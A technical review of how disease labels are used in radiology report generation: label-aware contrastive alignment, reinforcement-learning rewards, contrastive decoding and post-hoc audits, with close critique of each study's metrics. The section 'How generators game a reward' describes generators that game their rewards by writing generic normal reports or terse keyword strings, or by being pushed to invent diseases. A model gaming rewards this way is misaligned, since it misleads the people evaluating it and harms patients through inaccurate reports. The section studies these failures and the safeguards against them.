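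If 64 of the 128 texts fit a film, a model that recognizes every finding perfectly can only lower its loss to $\log 64$, or 4.16, which is 0.69 below the 4.85 for guessing. To go lower, the model has to tell the film's own text apart from 63 others that are just as true. Clues include a radiologist's favorite phrases, sentence order, a marker at the edge of the film and visible tubes. Clinical details, such as the size of an effusion, can also help if the list of facts leaves them out.

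The same problem appears in the direction of each training step. For a given film, let $p$ be the probabilities that the model gives to the texts in the batch. Let $e$ be the standard target, which is 1 for the film's own text and 0 for the rest, and let $q$ be a target that gives $1/m$ to every true text. Training changes the similarity scores in the direction $e - p$, which splits into two parts:

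$$e - p = (q - p) + (e - q)$$

The $q - p$ part trains the model to recognize which texts are true of the film, and it disappears once the model scores them all equally. The $e - q$ part does not depend on the model, so it never disappears. With 64 matching texts, it pushes the film's own text up with strength 63/64 and each of the other 63 down with strength 1/64.

Large batches make this worse. At the start of training, when every text has a probability of $1/B$, the ratio of the squared sizes of the two parts is:

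$$\frac{|e-q|^2}{|q-p|^2} = \frac{B(m-1)}{B-m}$$

When 64 texts match in a batch of 128, the ratio is 126, so the useful part is less than 1% of the total. When 512 texts match in a batch of 1,024, it is about 0.1%.

By the same formula, the fracture sentence is distorted much less. It fits about three films in a batch of 128, counting its own, so the useful part is about a third of the total. The distortion is therefore strongest for common statements, especially normal ones. Gao and colleagues argue that conflicts over rare findings still have a disproportionate effect because the model has so few examples of them to learn from. That is plausible, but they did not measure the damage for each finding.

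Their training runs on 60,000 frontal films showed both effects. With a batch of 128, zero-shot classification improved and then got worse, although the loss kept falling. With a batch of 1,024, the model learned almost nothing, and its loss stayed near the value expected from random guessing. A classifier with the same image encoder, trained on the same films, did not get worse late in training, so ordinary overfitting is an unlikely explanation for the decline.

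To test whether overlap between reports alone could cause these failures, the team built an artificial dataset of 60,000 images. Each image shows two cubes, a sphere and a cylinder, which represent the anatomy. Their colors, sizes and materials represent findings, and a program writes a report about them. Both failures still occurred without medical images, clinical language or labeling mistakes. The team could also calculate the loss floor before training, because the program records every fact, and performance peaked when the loss was close to that floor.

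Chest X-rays don't allow such an exact check, but they can show which part of the image the model matches to a phrase. Gao and colleagues compared the vector of a phrase with the vector of each part of the image and checked whether the best match fell inside a box that radiologists had approved. For cardiomegaly, it did so 39.4% of the time at the model's peak and 21.3% at the end of training, when the best matches had drifted from the heart to markers and devices.

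### What a corrected target changes

CorLIP, the team's correction, leaves the network and the loss formula alone and changes only the target. A labeler first converts each report into a list of facts. Let $C_{ij}$ be 1 if every fact in text $j$ is true of film $i$, and 0 otherwise. The new target is:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{C_{ij}}{\sum_{l} C_{il}}$$

The sentence "No pleural effusion" now matches every film without an effusion, whoever wrote it. The matching ignores facts that the text does not mention. A whole report rarely agrees with another film on everything, so it gets partial credit, such as 0.8 if four of its five facts are true of that film.

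The team tried CheXbert labels for 13 of the CheXpert categories and its own finer list of 30 labels that MedGemma assigned. MedGemma labeled 120,000 reports in about an hour and a half on a single graphics processor.

The table shows the results for models trained on single sentences. The first four columns are AUROC, averaged over findings and multiplied by 100. The last column is the percentage of phrases the model located correctly on the film.

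| Target | MIMIC-CXR, peak | MIMIC-CXR, end of training | CheXpert | VinDr | Phrases located |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 68.2 | 66.5 | 82.1 | 83.1 | 30.7 |
| Corrected, CheXbert labels | 81.6 | 81.4 | 85.6 | 83.7 | 37.7 |
| Corrected, MedGemma labels | 75.8 | 75.8 | 86.6 | 87.3 | 41.6 |

The largest gain, from 68.2 to 81.6, is on MIMIC-CXR, the test that favors the correction most because similar labelers produced the target and the test labels. With MedGemma labels the score was 75.8, below the 78.9 of an earlier correction by Ko and Park that Gao and colleagues reimplemented. The team also picked the peak using test scores, which slightly inflates every method's result. The scores at the end of training are safer to compare and show nearly the same gain.

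The tests on other hospitals' data are better evidence because the models had not trained on those films. CheXpert comes from Stanford, and VinDr is a Vietnamese collection that radiologists labeled for 28 findings. With MedGemma labels, the correction added 4.5 points on CheXpert and 4.2 on VinDr. With CheXbert labels, it added 3.5 points on CheXpert but only 0.6 on VinDr, whose findings extend well beyond the 13 categories. This is consistent with the correction helping mainly with findings in its schema, but the two sets of labels also came from different programs, which might explain some of the difference.

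Doubling the training set to 120,000 films helped the corrected model more than the standard one. The standard method's peak rose to only 70.6, while the corrected version with CheXbert labels reached 86.5. Among the methods tested, only corrected training on sentences still worked with batches of 1,024 and 2,048. Corrected training on whole reports failed at 1,024, probably because a single number cannot represent which of a report's facts are true of the film.

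The team also trained on 25,528 CT scans with 30 findings. Standard training on whole reports peaked at an AUROC of 67.9, standard training on sentences at 75.8, and corrected training on sentences at 79.3. Using sentences, which requires no labels, therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the total gain. Memory limits capped the CT batches at 18 scans, so the correction had fewer conflicts to remove.

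For X-rays, CorLIP counts uncertain findings as absent, a weakness that matters for false denials. If a radiologist wrote "cannot exclude pneumothorax", training matches the film with other patients' "No pneumothorax" sentences and pulls them together. The CT version avoids this by ignoring uncertain findings.

Gao and colleagues have not yet tested CorLIP in a report generator, and they list doing so as an important next step. Their results show that the encoder ranks films better, which may or may not change the reports a decoder generates.

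### Disease labels in the generator's alignment loss

Developers had already combined disease labels with alignment inside report generators, with less theory behind the choice. In 2021, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Radiology Report Generation with a Learned Knowledge Base and Multi-modal Alignment*, used a loss that compares distances. For each study, they sampled another patient's study. The film had to lie closer to its own report than to the other patient's film, by at least a margin $\mu$:

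$$\max\big(0,\; \mu + d(\text{film}, \text{report}) - d(\text{film}, \text{other film})\big)$$

Here $d$ is one minus the cosine similarity. A mirror-image term compares the report with the other patient's report. The margin depends on the labels:

$$\mu = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if all labels agree} \\ \max(0.5,\ \text{share of labels that differ}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The loss thus requires less separation between patients with the same labels. But with 14 labels, the margin is 0.5 whether two patients differ in one label, such as pneumothorax, or in seven. Even with a margin of zero, the loss separates two patients with identical labels if their films lie closer together than a film and its own report.

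Yang and colleagues tested image-text alignment separately from auxiliary classification, which few later papers do. Their results are BLEU scores for phrases of up to four words.

| Added to the generator | IU X-Ray | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.157 | 0.099 |
| Disease classification | 0.163 | 0.105 |
| Text alignment | 0.162 | 0.102 |
| Both | 0.174 | 0.111 |

Each helped about equally, and together they helped more. But BLEU measures wording, and the team did not report disease scores for these four versions, so the differences could reflect closer imitation of the radiologists' style.

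Four years later, Park, Heo and colleagues (2025), in *DART*, put alignment, classification and retrieval into one system. Its first stage trains on the sum of four terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + 10\,\gamma$$

The alignment term is the standard contrastive loss. For each film, the system also finds the $k$ reports with the closest vectors among those it has recently processed and passes them to the decoder. The last term, $\gamma$, measures how much the disease labels of those reports differ from the film's own, and is meant to make the search return reports with the same findings.

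The terms partly conflict because the standard contrastive loss pushes a film away from other patients' reports even when they describe the same diseases, while $\gamma$ penalizes the system if those reports are not among the film's nearest. It is also unclear how $\gamma$ changes the encoders, because its formula contains only fixed labels and choosing the top $k$ reports is a yes-or-no step that gradients cannot pass through in the usual way.

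In a second stage, DART converts its draft report back into a vector and trains a module to bring that vector closer to the image's vector. This can correct a draft that doesn't match the image. It is less likely to catch a mistake made by the encoders, such as encoding a skin fold as a pneumothorax, because the two vectors would already be close.

The supplement to *DART* (2025) adds the method's parts one at a time on IU X-Ray, starting from a generator that already has a disease classifier.

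| Version | BLEU, up to four words | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|
| Generator with classifier | 0.124 | 0.326 |
| With contrastive alignment | 0.137 | 0.355 |
| With retrieved reports | 0.174 | 0.358 |
| With label matching | 0.182 | 0.386 |
| With self-correction | 0.208 | 0.411 |

Alignment improved the wording scores even though a classifier was already in place, but retrieval added almost three times as much to BLEU. Retrieval supplies actual sentences about similar patients, which makes a draft's wording more like a radiologist's. These scores do not measure whether it also made the findings more accurate.

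The supplement also compares the self-correction module with GPT-4, which received the film, the retrieved reports and the first draft. In one case, GPT-4 added signs of chronic lung disease and scarring at the top of both lungs, neither of which matched the radiologist's report. A general model can fabricate findings while correcting a draft.

*CliQ-RRG* (Raghaw, Dar and colleagues, 2026) lists DART's disease scores on MIMIC-CXR as 0.533 for precision, 0.520 for recall and 0.546 for F1. An F1 cannot be higher than both precision and recall if all three use the same averaging and treat undefined cases in the same way. Either the scores were calculated differently or one of them is a mistake, so the F1 is not a reliable basis for ranking DART against other systems.

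### Plain and label-aware alignment compared

Raghaw and colleagues use the labels to define which pairs match. Their system, CliQ-RRG, predicts one of four states for each of 13 diseases. A film and a report count as a match if their label lists are identical or similar enough. The film's loss is:

$$-\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P} \log \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{h} e^{s_h}}$$

Here $P$ is the set of matching reports in the batch, and $s_h$ is the film's similarity to report $h$. This has the same form as CorLIP's loss, in which every match gets an equal share of the target. However, CorLIP's sentence version matches a film to any statement that is true of it, while CliQ-RRG determines matches by comparing two patients' complete label lists.

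Comparing complete label lists works poorly for rare findings. If a match requires identical labels, a film with a pneumothorax needs another patient who also agrees on the 12 other diseases. CliQ-RRG trains with batches of 16, so if 2% of patients have a pneumothorax, a film showing one would share its batch with a second case only about a quarter of the time. If the rule accepts lists that are merely similar, training can align a film showing a pneumothorax with a report that rules one out, provided the other labels agree.

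The researchers tested each part separately on MIMIC-CXR. Their F1 scores equal the harmonic mean of precision and recall to within rounding, so the scores appear to be micro averages and can be converted into approximate counts. The last two columns give these counts as true and false findings per 100 findings in the reference reports.

| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 | Found | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
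| Basic generator | 0.455 | 0.471 | 0.463 | 47 | 56 |
| Plain alignment | 0.472 | 0.493 | 0.482 | 49 | 55 |
| Label-aware alignment, with predicted labels | 0.511 | 0.541 | 0.526 | 54 | 52 |
| Complete system | 0.601 | 0.621 | 0.610 | 62 | 41 |

Plain alignment changed little. The label-aware version found five more real findings than plain alignment and reported three fewer false ones. Lowering the cut-off could not have achieved both. When the generator also used the patient's earlier films, the gain was almost the same (from 0.508 to 0.553).

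But the label-aware version differs from the plain one both in its alignment target and in passing the predicted labels to the decoder. The labels could account for the whole gain of 0.044, since diagnosis prompts alone raised F1 by 0.074 in PromptMRG, although with a different kind of averaging. Separating the two effects would require testing a version with predicted labels in the decoder but plain alignment. The complete system also uses earlier films and text from a medical knowledge graph, so its score of 0.610 does not measure the effect of alignment alone.

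During training, CliQ-RRG gives the decoder key phrases from the radiologist's report. A new film has no report, so the decoder then has only the image vectors and the predicted labels. The design assumes that alignment has made the image vectors a good substitute for the missing phrases. If it has not, the decoder may have learned to rely on phrases it will not have for new films.

Because the matches depend on predicted labels, Raghaw and colleagues also tested the effect of wrong labels by corrupting a share of those that define the matches and leaving everything else unchanged. With 10% corrupted, the classifier's F1 fell from 0.505 to 0.481. With 30% corrupted, F1 fell to 0.402, and BLEU for phrases of up to four words fell from 0.283 to 0.221. A much simpler version with plain alignment and the patient's earlier films had a BLEU of 0.233, so label-aware alignment can make reports worse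 if enough of the labels are wrong.

The final output of CliQ-RRG is a list of yes-or-no questions and answers, which a language model writes from the draft report. A senior radiologist compared 500 of these pairs with the reference reports and judged only two (0.4%) to be hallucinated. This rate is hard to reconcile with the draft reports' precision of about 0.60. The radiologist's "clinically acceptable" group apparently included six missing findings and one finding placed on the wrong side, so the standard was fairly lenient. Judging single answers is also easier than judging a whole report.

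### What alignment adds to a classifier

The clearest advantage of aligning images with report text is that it covers findings outside the label schema. CorLIP corrects only sentences that contain a listed fact, and it matches every other sentence only to its original report. For a rare unlisted finding, this is nearly correct. If 0.5% of patients have a goiter, a batch of 128 contains on average fewer than one other film with a goiter, so few true matches are treated as mismatches. In the 2026 CXR-LT competition, the winner's image-text model ranked films with goiter well without labels, which is evidence for this advantage, though it did poorly on thin bones.

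For findings on the list, the best evidence comes from Gao and colleagues. Their corrected model, trained on sentences, ranked MIMIC-CXR films better than a classifier with the same image encoder and training films. Both models used disease labels, so the comparison is between two ways of using them. The standard method, which uses no labels, did clearly worse than the classifier.

Alignment may also help locate findings, because it links phrases to parts of the film. The correction raised the share of correctly located phrases from 30.7% to 41.6%, but most were still in the wrong place. Gao and colleagues did not run their classifier on this test, so it is unknown whether alignment locates findings better than a classifier would.

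The case for severity is weaker. Both of CorLIP's schemas record only whether a finding is present, so "small pleural effusion" and "large pleural effusion" match the same films. The standard target provides some training signal for telling them apart, because size helps to identify a film's own report, but the correction removes that signal. With the 13-category schema, the correction also removes the signal for telling left from right. Gao and colleagues suggest adding severity to future targets. TRRG's phrases include severity and location, but the team scored its reports only by word overlap and disease labels, neither of which shows whether the size or side was right.

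A better encoder may also fail to improve the reports. In the CT experiments of Maye-Lasserre and colleagues, improved encoders barely changed the generator's scores, and PromptMRG's decoder benefited from predicted labels but not from the classifier's image features. Alignment may therefore help most when the decoder receives its result as text, such as retrieved sentences or disease phrases. The DART experiment suggests the same, but only for wording.

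None of these studies gives results by disease frequency, so their averages allow only a rough inference. CorLIP's gain of 13.4 points on MIMIC-CXR is the mean of 14 equally weighted categories. If the six rarest had gained nothing, the other eight would have had to gain an average of more than 23 points, so some of the rare ones probably improved. However, the AUROC for a rare finding can improve while most reports of it remain false.

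To measure the effect on reports, a team could train the same decoder with four encoders: one without extra training, one with a classifier, one with standard alignment and one with corrected alignment. The decoder would have to receive the same labels in all four versions, or in none. The team would count fabricated and missed findings separately for common and rare diseases, and also score the reported size and side of findings. Gao and colleagues have already trained the encoders for most of this comparison.

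## Using labels as rewards, during writing and in checks afterwards

Developers can also apply disease labels to the text itself. They can score whole reports during training and reward the accurate ones, adjust the decoder's word probabilities during writing, or compare a finished draft with a classifier's predictions from the image. Some of these methods need no retraining, which matters to hospitals that cannot modify the generator they bought.

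### Rewarding whole reports

Word-by-word training cannot use a disease F1 directly, because the score exists only once the report is complete. Reinforcement learning gets around this by trial and error. The generator writes several drafts for the same film, a program scores each one, and training makes the better drafts more likely. Most recent work uses a version called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in which the training signal for draft $i$ is:

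$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the draft's score, or reward, and the mean and standard deviation are calculated over all the drafts for that film. A positive $A_i$ raises the probability of every word in the draft, and a negative one lowers it.

Suppose the generator writes four drafts for the invented film with a left effusion and a right pneumothorax, and the reward is the F1 score for diseases.

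| Draft | Reward | Difference from the mean |
|---|---|---|
| "Left pleural effusion. Right pneumothorax." | 1.00 | +0.46 |
| "Left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax." | 0.67 | +0.13 |
| "Cardiomegaly. Left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax." | 0.50 | −0.04 |
| "No acute disease." | 0.00 | −0.54 |

Training makes the first two drafts more likely. One of them wrongly denies a finding, but it still scored above the group's average. Training also gives every word in a draft equal credit, so it reinforces "No pneumothorax" as much as "Left pleural effusion".

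*Hallucination Mitigating for Medical Report Generation* (Zhao, Xia and Li, 2026) added a reward of this kind to LLaVA, a general multimodal language model. Sixty percent of the reward came from the F1 score between the draft's CheXpert labels and the reference report's, and the rest from GPT-3.5's rating of how well the two reports agreed in meaning and style.

On MIMIC-CXR, the rewards raised precision from 0.296 to 0.322 and recall from 0.163 to 0.253. The reported F1 rose from 0.153 to 0.282, but the two F1 scores don't seem to follow the same formula, since only the 0.282 matches the harmonic mean of its precision and recall. Computed that way, the starting F1 would be 0.210 and the gain would be about 7 points instead of 13. If the precision and recall are micro averages, the rewards added 9 true findings and about 15 false ones for every 100 findings in the reference reports.

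The full system, which also retrieves text that matches the film, reached an F1 of 0.415. Its F1 fell to 0.315 without the disease reward and to 0.317 without the GPT-3.5 reward, so the disease labels helped about as much as GPT-3.5's general assessment of the draft.

### Why rewards reach rare findings last

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen statements that the generator already produces. If the generator has a 2% chance of reporting a pneumothorax in each draft for a film, there is only a 15% chance that at least one of eight drafts will report it. If the chance per draft is 30%, that rises to 94%. When all eight drafts deny the pneumothorax, they all receive the same reward for that finding, so they provide no training signal about it.

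*OraPO* (2026), presented at the computer vision conference CVPR, scores each draft for the reward by splitting it into single facts and checking them against the disease labels. When all the drafts for a rare or difficult study fail, it trains the generator to prefer the radiologist's report to its own attempts.

*EditGRPO* (Zhang, Malon and colleagues, 2025) corrects the drafts instead. The generator writes five drafts for each film, and a program uses the reference report to make an edited copy of each. The program can replace a sentence that contradicts the reference, delete an unsupported one or add a missing one. In the invented case, it might replace "No pneumothorax" with "Small right pneumothorax". The edited copy scores higher than the original, and each film's set of drafts includes an example of the finding that the generator would not have written itself.

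Editing single sentences worked better than replacing the whole text. When the program replaced whole paragraphs or reports, the average score across seven metrics on MIMIC-CXR was 0.438, slightly below the 0.440 from supervised training alone. With sentence edits it was 0.472. The generator would hardly ever produce the replacement text itself, so learning from it changes the generator a lot at once.

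### Paying more for rare findings

Developers can also help rare findings by giving them a larger reward. Lung opacity is about 19 times as common as pneumothorax in the MIMIC-CXR test set. Suppose a reward gave 1 point for a correct opacity and 19 for a correct pneumothorax, and subtracted 1 for any false finding. The generator would gain on average by reporting a pneumothorax whenever its probability was above 1 in 20. On films at that threshold, it would report 19 false pneumothoraxes for each real one. The weight therefore sets how many false findings the developer accepts for one more detection, even if nobody chose it for that purpose.

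Zhang, Malon and colleagues tested a bonus for rare findings on IU X-Ray, using the version of their method without edits. The baseline macro F1 was 5.3%. A reward based only on RadGraph and RaTE, a similar score that is less sensitive to phrasing, lowered it to 3.6%. Adding micro F1 for the 14 categories to the reward raised macro F1 to 6.1%, and then adding the bonus lowered it to 5.5%.

All of these scores are too low to support a conclusion. If two-thirds of the patients were healthy, a generator that wrote a normal report for everyone would score 5.7%, entirely from the "No Finding" category. The 0.6-point drop is also tiny, since one extra correct finding in a category with 20 positive films can add 0.7 points to the macro average. The experiment doesn't show that the bonus hurts or that micro F1 is the better reward for rare diseases.

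Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation*. Their system, ARIVE, inspects regions of the film one by one and writes down its reasoning before composing the report. They trained it on four rewards at once, three of which give extra weight to uncommon labels or regions. The table shows F1 over the 14 categories, in percent, without and with reward training. It compares ARIVE with EditGRPO and with two models that Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025) trained with RadCliQ as the reward in *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*.

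| System | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, a general model | 35.3 → 47.4 | 20.4 → 22.3 |
| RadVLM, a radiology model | 49.0 → 57.0 | 30.5 → 33.4 |
| EditGRPO without the edits | 51.4 → 54.7 | 33.4 → 34.8 |
| EditGRPO | 51.4 → 55.9 | 33.4 → 36.7 |
| ARIVE | 55.0 → 60.3 | 41.0 → 43.7 |

In every row, micro F1 rose by more points than macro F1, so the benefit went mainly to common findings. This was true even of ARIVE, which gives rare labels extra weight. ARIVE had a higher F1 than all six comparison models in six categories, which were "No Finding" and five of the most common abnormalities. Its macro F1 was not significantly better than that of Qwen3.5, a general model not specially trained in radiology.

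The edits are the exception, adding 1.2 points to micro F1 and 1.9 to macro F1. This fits the idea that rare findings score poorly because the generator seldom reports them. But Huang, Lin and colleagues changed all four rewards together, so it is unclear how ARIVE would have performed without the weighting.

### How generators game a reward

Reinforcement learning can raise a report generator's score without making it better at reading films. Zhang, Malon and colleagues began one run without any supervised training on radiology reports. The generator ended up writing generic normal reports, and its micro F1 was 13.8%, compared with 51.4% after ordinary training. Normal films greatly outnumber abnormal ones, and "No Finding" is one of the 14 categories, so a normal report gets full marks on a healthy patient.

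Leaving that category out can create the opposite problem. If an undefined F1 counts as zero, a draft that names no disease always earns a reward of zero, whether the patient is healthy or sick. Naming a disease then never lowers the reward and sometimes raises it, so training encourages the generator to invent diseases.

Gundersen and colleagues trained RadVLM separately on each of four rewards. Training on RadGraph F1 improved that score but not the others, and the reports became very short. A short report keeps precision high because it contains only the terms most likely to match. RadGraph also doesn't require readable sentences, so a string of keywords could score well.

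Musinguzi, Katumba and Mitra (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning*, had a model list regions of the X-ray, each with a box and a finding, before writing the report. When they rewarded only the position of the boxes, the model placed them correctly but wrote identical findings for different regions. They fixed this by rewarding a finding only if its box overlapped the true region sufficiently.

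With both rewards, RadGraph F1 was 23.7, compared with 21.2 with neither. Rewarding only the findings gave 20.3, which Musinguzi and colleagues attribute to the model learning correct findings for the wrong regions. The data behind that explanation are doubtful, because the five scores for this version are identical to those in another experiment, where the model is described as receiving both rewards but without the overlap condition. One run was probably reported in two tables under different descriptions.

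The usual protection against gaming is a penalty for drifting too far from a saved copy of the starting model. A strong penalty stops the generator from learning much, and a weak one lets it exploit the reward. *REVA-PO* adjusts the penalty for each draft, relaxing it for good drafts on which the saved copy had low confidence and tightening it for poor ones. Every few passes through the data, it also resets both the generator and the saved copy to the version that did best on separate validation reports. This discards any gaming that the validation score can detect, but that score combines measures of wording with RadGraph, so it cannot detect all gaming.

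A simpler safeguard is to evaluate the model with a score that was not part of the reward. RadVLM's GREEN score, for example, rose from 29.1 to 32.7 although training did not use it. Gundersen and colleagues point out that GREEN can favor longer reports, so it is also useful to check report length.

These gains do not require disease labels. REVA-PO's reward is BLEU, which cannot detect a reversed diagnosis, yet its F1 for diseases was 4.5% higher, in relative terms, than the best earlier result. For RadVLM, rewards based on wording or general similarity of meaning also improved every score. Scoring complete drafts seems to help in itself, perhaps because the generator trains on its own text instead of always continuing text written by a radiologist.

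### Changing word probabilities during writing

Clinical contrastive decoding (CCD) changes how a generator chooses words without changing the generator itself. Zhang, Meng and colleagues proposed it after finding that clinical notes in the prompt could mislead a generator, so they use a separate disease classifier instead of the notes. The method is unrelated to the contrastive training that aligns images with text.

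For each film, it works as follows:

1. The classifier gives a probability $s$ for each of the 14 CheXpert categories.
2. The program adds the names of the categories above 50% to the prompt, with an instruction to attend to them.
3. At each word, the generator calculates its probabilities twice, with the original prompt and with the extended one.
4. The program averages the two sets of probabilities on a logarithmic scale.
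5. It then raises or lowers the probability of each disease's name according to $s$.

Leaving aside routine settings such as penalties for repetition, the score for a word $w$ comes to:

$$(1-\alpha)\log P_{\text{plain}}(w) + \alpha \log P_{\text{labels}}(w) + \beta\, b(w)$$

The team set both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0.5. The term $b$ is zero except for words that name a disease, where it is $\log\frac{s}{1-s}$, limited to the range from $-\log 10$ to $\log 10$.

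Suppose the decoder is about to start the sentence on the pneumothorax. With the original prompt, it gives "No" a probability of 90% and "Small" 10%. With "Pneumothorax" in the prompt, it gives them 20% and 80%. Averaging the two sets of probabilities on a logarithmic scale gives "No" 60% and "Small" 40%, so a decoder that picks the most likely word still writes a false denial. With $\alpha$ at 0.75, "Small" would be more likely.

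Step 5 multiplies the odds of the disease's name by at most $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, even when the classifier is certain. It also doesn't account for negation. If the film shows a pneumothorax but the decoder has already written "No", a confident classifier makes "pneumothorax" a more likely next word, which completes the false denial. If the film shows no pneumothorax, the step makes the correct "No pneumothorax" less likely, as well as the false "Small pneumothorax". Only the labels in the prompt can affect the choice between "No" and "Small".

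The table gives F1 over the 14 categories on MIMIC-CXR, in percent.

| Generator | Alone | With CCD |
|---|---|---|
| MAIRA-2 | 10.6 | 16.0 |
| LLaVA-Med | 21.9 | 33.1 |
| Libra | 51.8 | 52.8 |
| LLaVA-Rad | 54.5 | 54.6 |

CCD greatly improved the weak generators but barely helped the strong ones. The paper's most prominent result, for MAIRA-2, also relies on a baseline that is hard to accept as fair. Gundersen and colleagues measured MAIRA-2's macro F1 at 35.8% and its micro F1 at 52.1%, also with single frontal films from MIMIC-CXR. Judging by how common each finding is in the test set, a program that reported each finding at random half the time would score more than 20% by either average. Something about the setup, perhaps the prompt, must have kept MAIRA-2 from working properly, and CCD recovered only part of the lost performance.

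Zhang, Meng and colleagues say that labels in the prompt address missed findings and that adjusting disease names addresses fabricated ones. They report only F1 for diseases, not precision or recall, so their results cannot confirm either claim. With MAIRA-2, each method alone raised F1 by at most 1.5 points, and the two together raised it by 5.5.

Visual contrastive decoding, which uses no classifier, came close to CCD on F1 over the 14 categories, raising MAIRA-2's score to 15.5%. It compares the word probabilities for the real film with those for a distorted copy, and favors words that depend on the real one. It did much worse than CCD on the five common findings (19.2% against 27.1%).

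#### When the classifier is wrong

In one test of CCD, random numbers replaced the classifier's outputs to show the effect of a bad classifier. MAIRA-2's F1 was 10.3%, almost the same as without CCD, and its RadGraph score barely changed, so the decoder evidently did not just copy the random labels into the report.

Zhang, Meng and colleagues conclude that the method falls back safely when the classifier is unreliable, but a score that starts at 10.6% has little room to fall. Random numbers are also a mild failure, because a real classifier tends to make the same mistake on every similar film, such as missing pneumothoraxes at the top of the lung, and its wrong label may agree with the decoder's language prior. Flipping the classifier's labels for a strong generator such as Libra would be a better test.

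The paper describes the classifier as trained on MIMIC-CXR in one place and on CheXpert in another, so it is also unclear whether its training X-rays came from the same hospital as the test X-rays. Replacing it with MedSigLIP, a model that matches medical images to text and needs no training on the categories, gave about the same F1 (16.6%).

CCD makes writing a report take about 45% longer. It needs the probability of every word, which commercial models behind an online service usually don't provide. It also pulls answers toward the 14 categories. When LLaVA-Med answered questions about films with CCD, its scores fell slightly on the location and type of findings. In the examples the team examined, reducing $\alpha$ to 0.3 produced more specific answers.

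### Building the classifier into every layer

*LEAD* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also uses classifiers during writing, but trains the generator to work with them. A small classifier for each of the 14 categories reads the output of the image encoder. The system weights each classifier's internal features by that classifier's confidence and combines them into one vector. It then gives each layer of the language model its own adapted version of that vector.

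A learned gate in each layer controls how much of the vector to add at each word. The gate can in principle stay nearly closed while the decoder writes "the visualized" and open when the decoder reaches a diagnosis. This gives the decoder repeated access to the classifier's evidence, whereas a label in the prompt competes with a growing amount of text.

The team compared several ways of connecting the same classifiers to Qwen3-VL, a general multimodal model. They measured macro F1 on CheXpert Plus, a Stanford collection of chest X-rays with full reports.

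| Connection | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| No classifier | 0.274 |
| Auxiliary classification only | 0.275 |
| Same vector for every layer, with gates | 0.281 |
| Adapted vector for each layer, without gates | 0.279 |
| Predicted labels in the prompt | 0.291 |
| Adapted vector for each layer, with gates | 0.346 |

Auxiliary classification barely helped, and labels in the prompt helped slightly more, as in PromptMRG. The jump to 0.346 is harder to interpret because it appeared only with the largest of three versions of Qwen3-VL. With the two smaller versions, the full method raised macro F1 by 0.006 and 0.012, neither a statistically significant gain. On MIMIC-CXR, the largest version gained 0.042. The team compared the connections only on the version where the method worked best, so the advantage over a simple prompt may not hold for other models.

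The classifiers are only moderately good, with an average AUROC of 0.779 across the categories. Yang, Tian and colleagues also cite the classifiers' 88% accuracy, but most labels are negative, so a classifier that never found anything would also be right most of the time.

One of the paper's examples contains an error that the scores would not reflect. The baseline wrongly described a normal heart and no effusion, and LEAD's report corrected both errors. But LEAD's report also mentions the removal of a catheter since an earlier film, and the reference report does not mention this removal. The 14 labels do not cover change over time, so the classifiers could not have prevented this error.

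Radiologists can interpret labels in a prompt but not the vectors inside the network, so if they disagree with the classifier, they cannot correct its output before the report is written.

### Writing from retrieved phrases

*RA-RRG* (2025) restricts the source material for each report to key phrases that a language model extracts from past reports. For a new film, an image encoder aligned with those phrases retrieves the ones that fit best, and a language model composes the report from them. The language model needs no further training, so a hospital can replace it or add phrases to the collection without starting again.

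This limits what the language model can invent, because it has no other source of findings, but errors move to the retrieval step. A retrieved phrase such as "small right pneumothorax" describes another patient. If the encoder recognizes a pneumothorax but not its size, the report gives the size of the other patient's pneumothorax. A rare finding can appear only if a past report described it and the encoder ranks that phrase above many common ones.

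Zhao and colleagues use retrieved text more loosely, as an extra input alongside the image. Their program searches a collection of 100,000 statements for the ten that best match the image, then keeps the five of those that best match the patient's history and the reason for the examination. This second step removes irrelevant statements but also favors whatever the referring doctor suspected.

### Checking the finished draft

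An audit works with any report generator, including one that hospital staff can use only through a vendor's website. Warr and colleagues trained image classifiers for this purpose, and their system compares the classifiers' labels for the film with the labels of the draft report. Drafts that agreed with the classifiers had higher F1 scores than the unfiltered drafts, and using the classifiers' confidence improved the selection further.

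An audit is much better at catching fabricated findings than missed ones. Suppose 200 of 10,000 patients have a rare finding, and a generator reports it for 60 of them and for 98 patients who don't have it. The auditing classifier detects the finding in 70% of patients who have it and wrongly detects it in 5% of those who don't, and its mistakes are independent of the generator's.

| Draft | Patient has the finding | Films | Classifier disagrees |
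|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the finding | Yes | 60 | 18 |
| Reports the finding | No | 98 | 93 |
| Does not report it | Yes | 140 | 98 |
| Does not report it | No | 9,702 | 485 |

When the draft reports the finding, 93 of the 111 warnings (84%) are correct, compared with only 98 of 583 (17%) when it does not. A radiologist would soon learn to ignore the second kind, even though it catches more real errors. If there were 14 such findings and their warnings were independent, about 63% of reports would carry at least one warning.

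Software that automatically deleted every disputed finding would gain precision but lose recall, as RADAR's agreement rule did when it raised precision from 38% to 89% and lowered recall from 30% to 21%. Asking a radiologist to recheck disputed findings avoids the loss of recall but takes time.

A fact-checking model takes the film and one sentence from the draft and estimates whether the film supports that sentence. Mahmood and colleagues (2024), in *Anatomically-Grounded Fact Checking of Automated Chest X-ray Reports*, trained one on films paired with real and deliberately altered statements. The alterations change locations as well as findings, so the checker can catch an effusion reported on the wrong side, an error that a classifier with 14 labels would miss.

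Such a checker can test a statement like "No pneumothorax" but cannot detect a finding that the report omits. It is also trained on artificial errors, so it may learn to recognize findings that clearly don't belong on the film and still accept the plausible fabrications that a language prior produces, such as edema in a patient with an enlarged heart.

ARIVE's written reasoning allows a different kind of check, because a reviewer can trace each finding to the region it came from. In a paired test, reviewers caught more of the faulty reports when they could see the reasoning, but they took longer.

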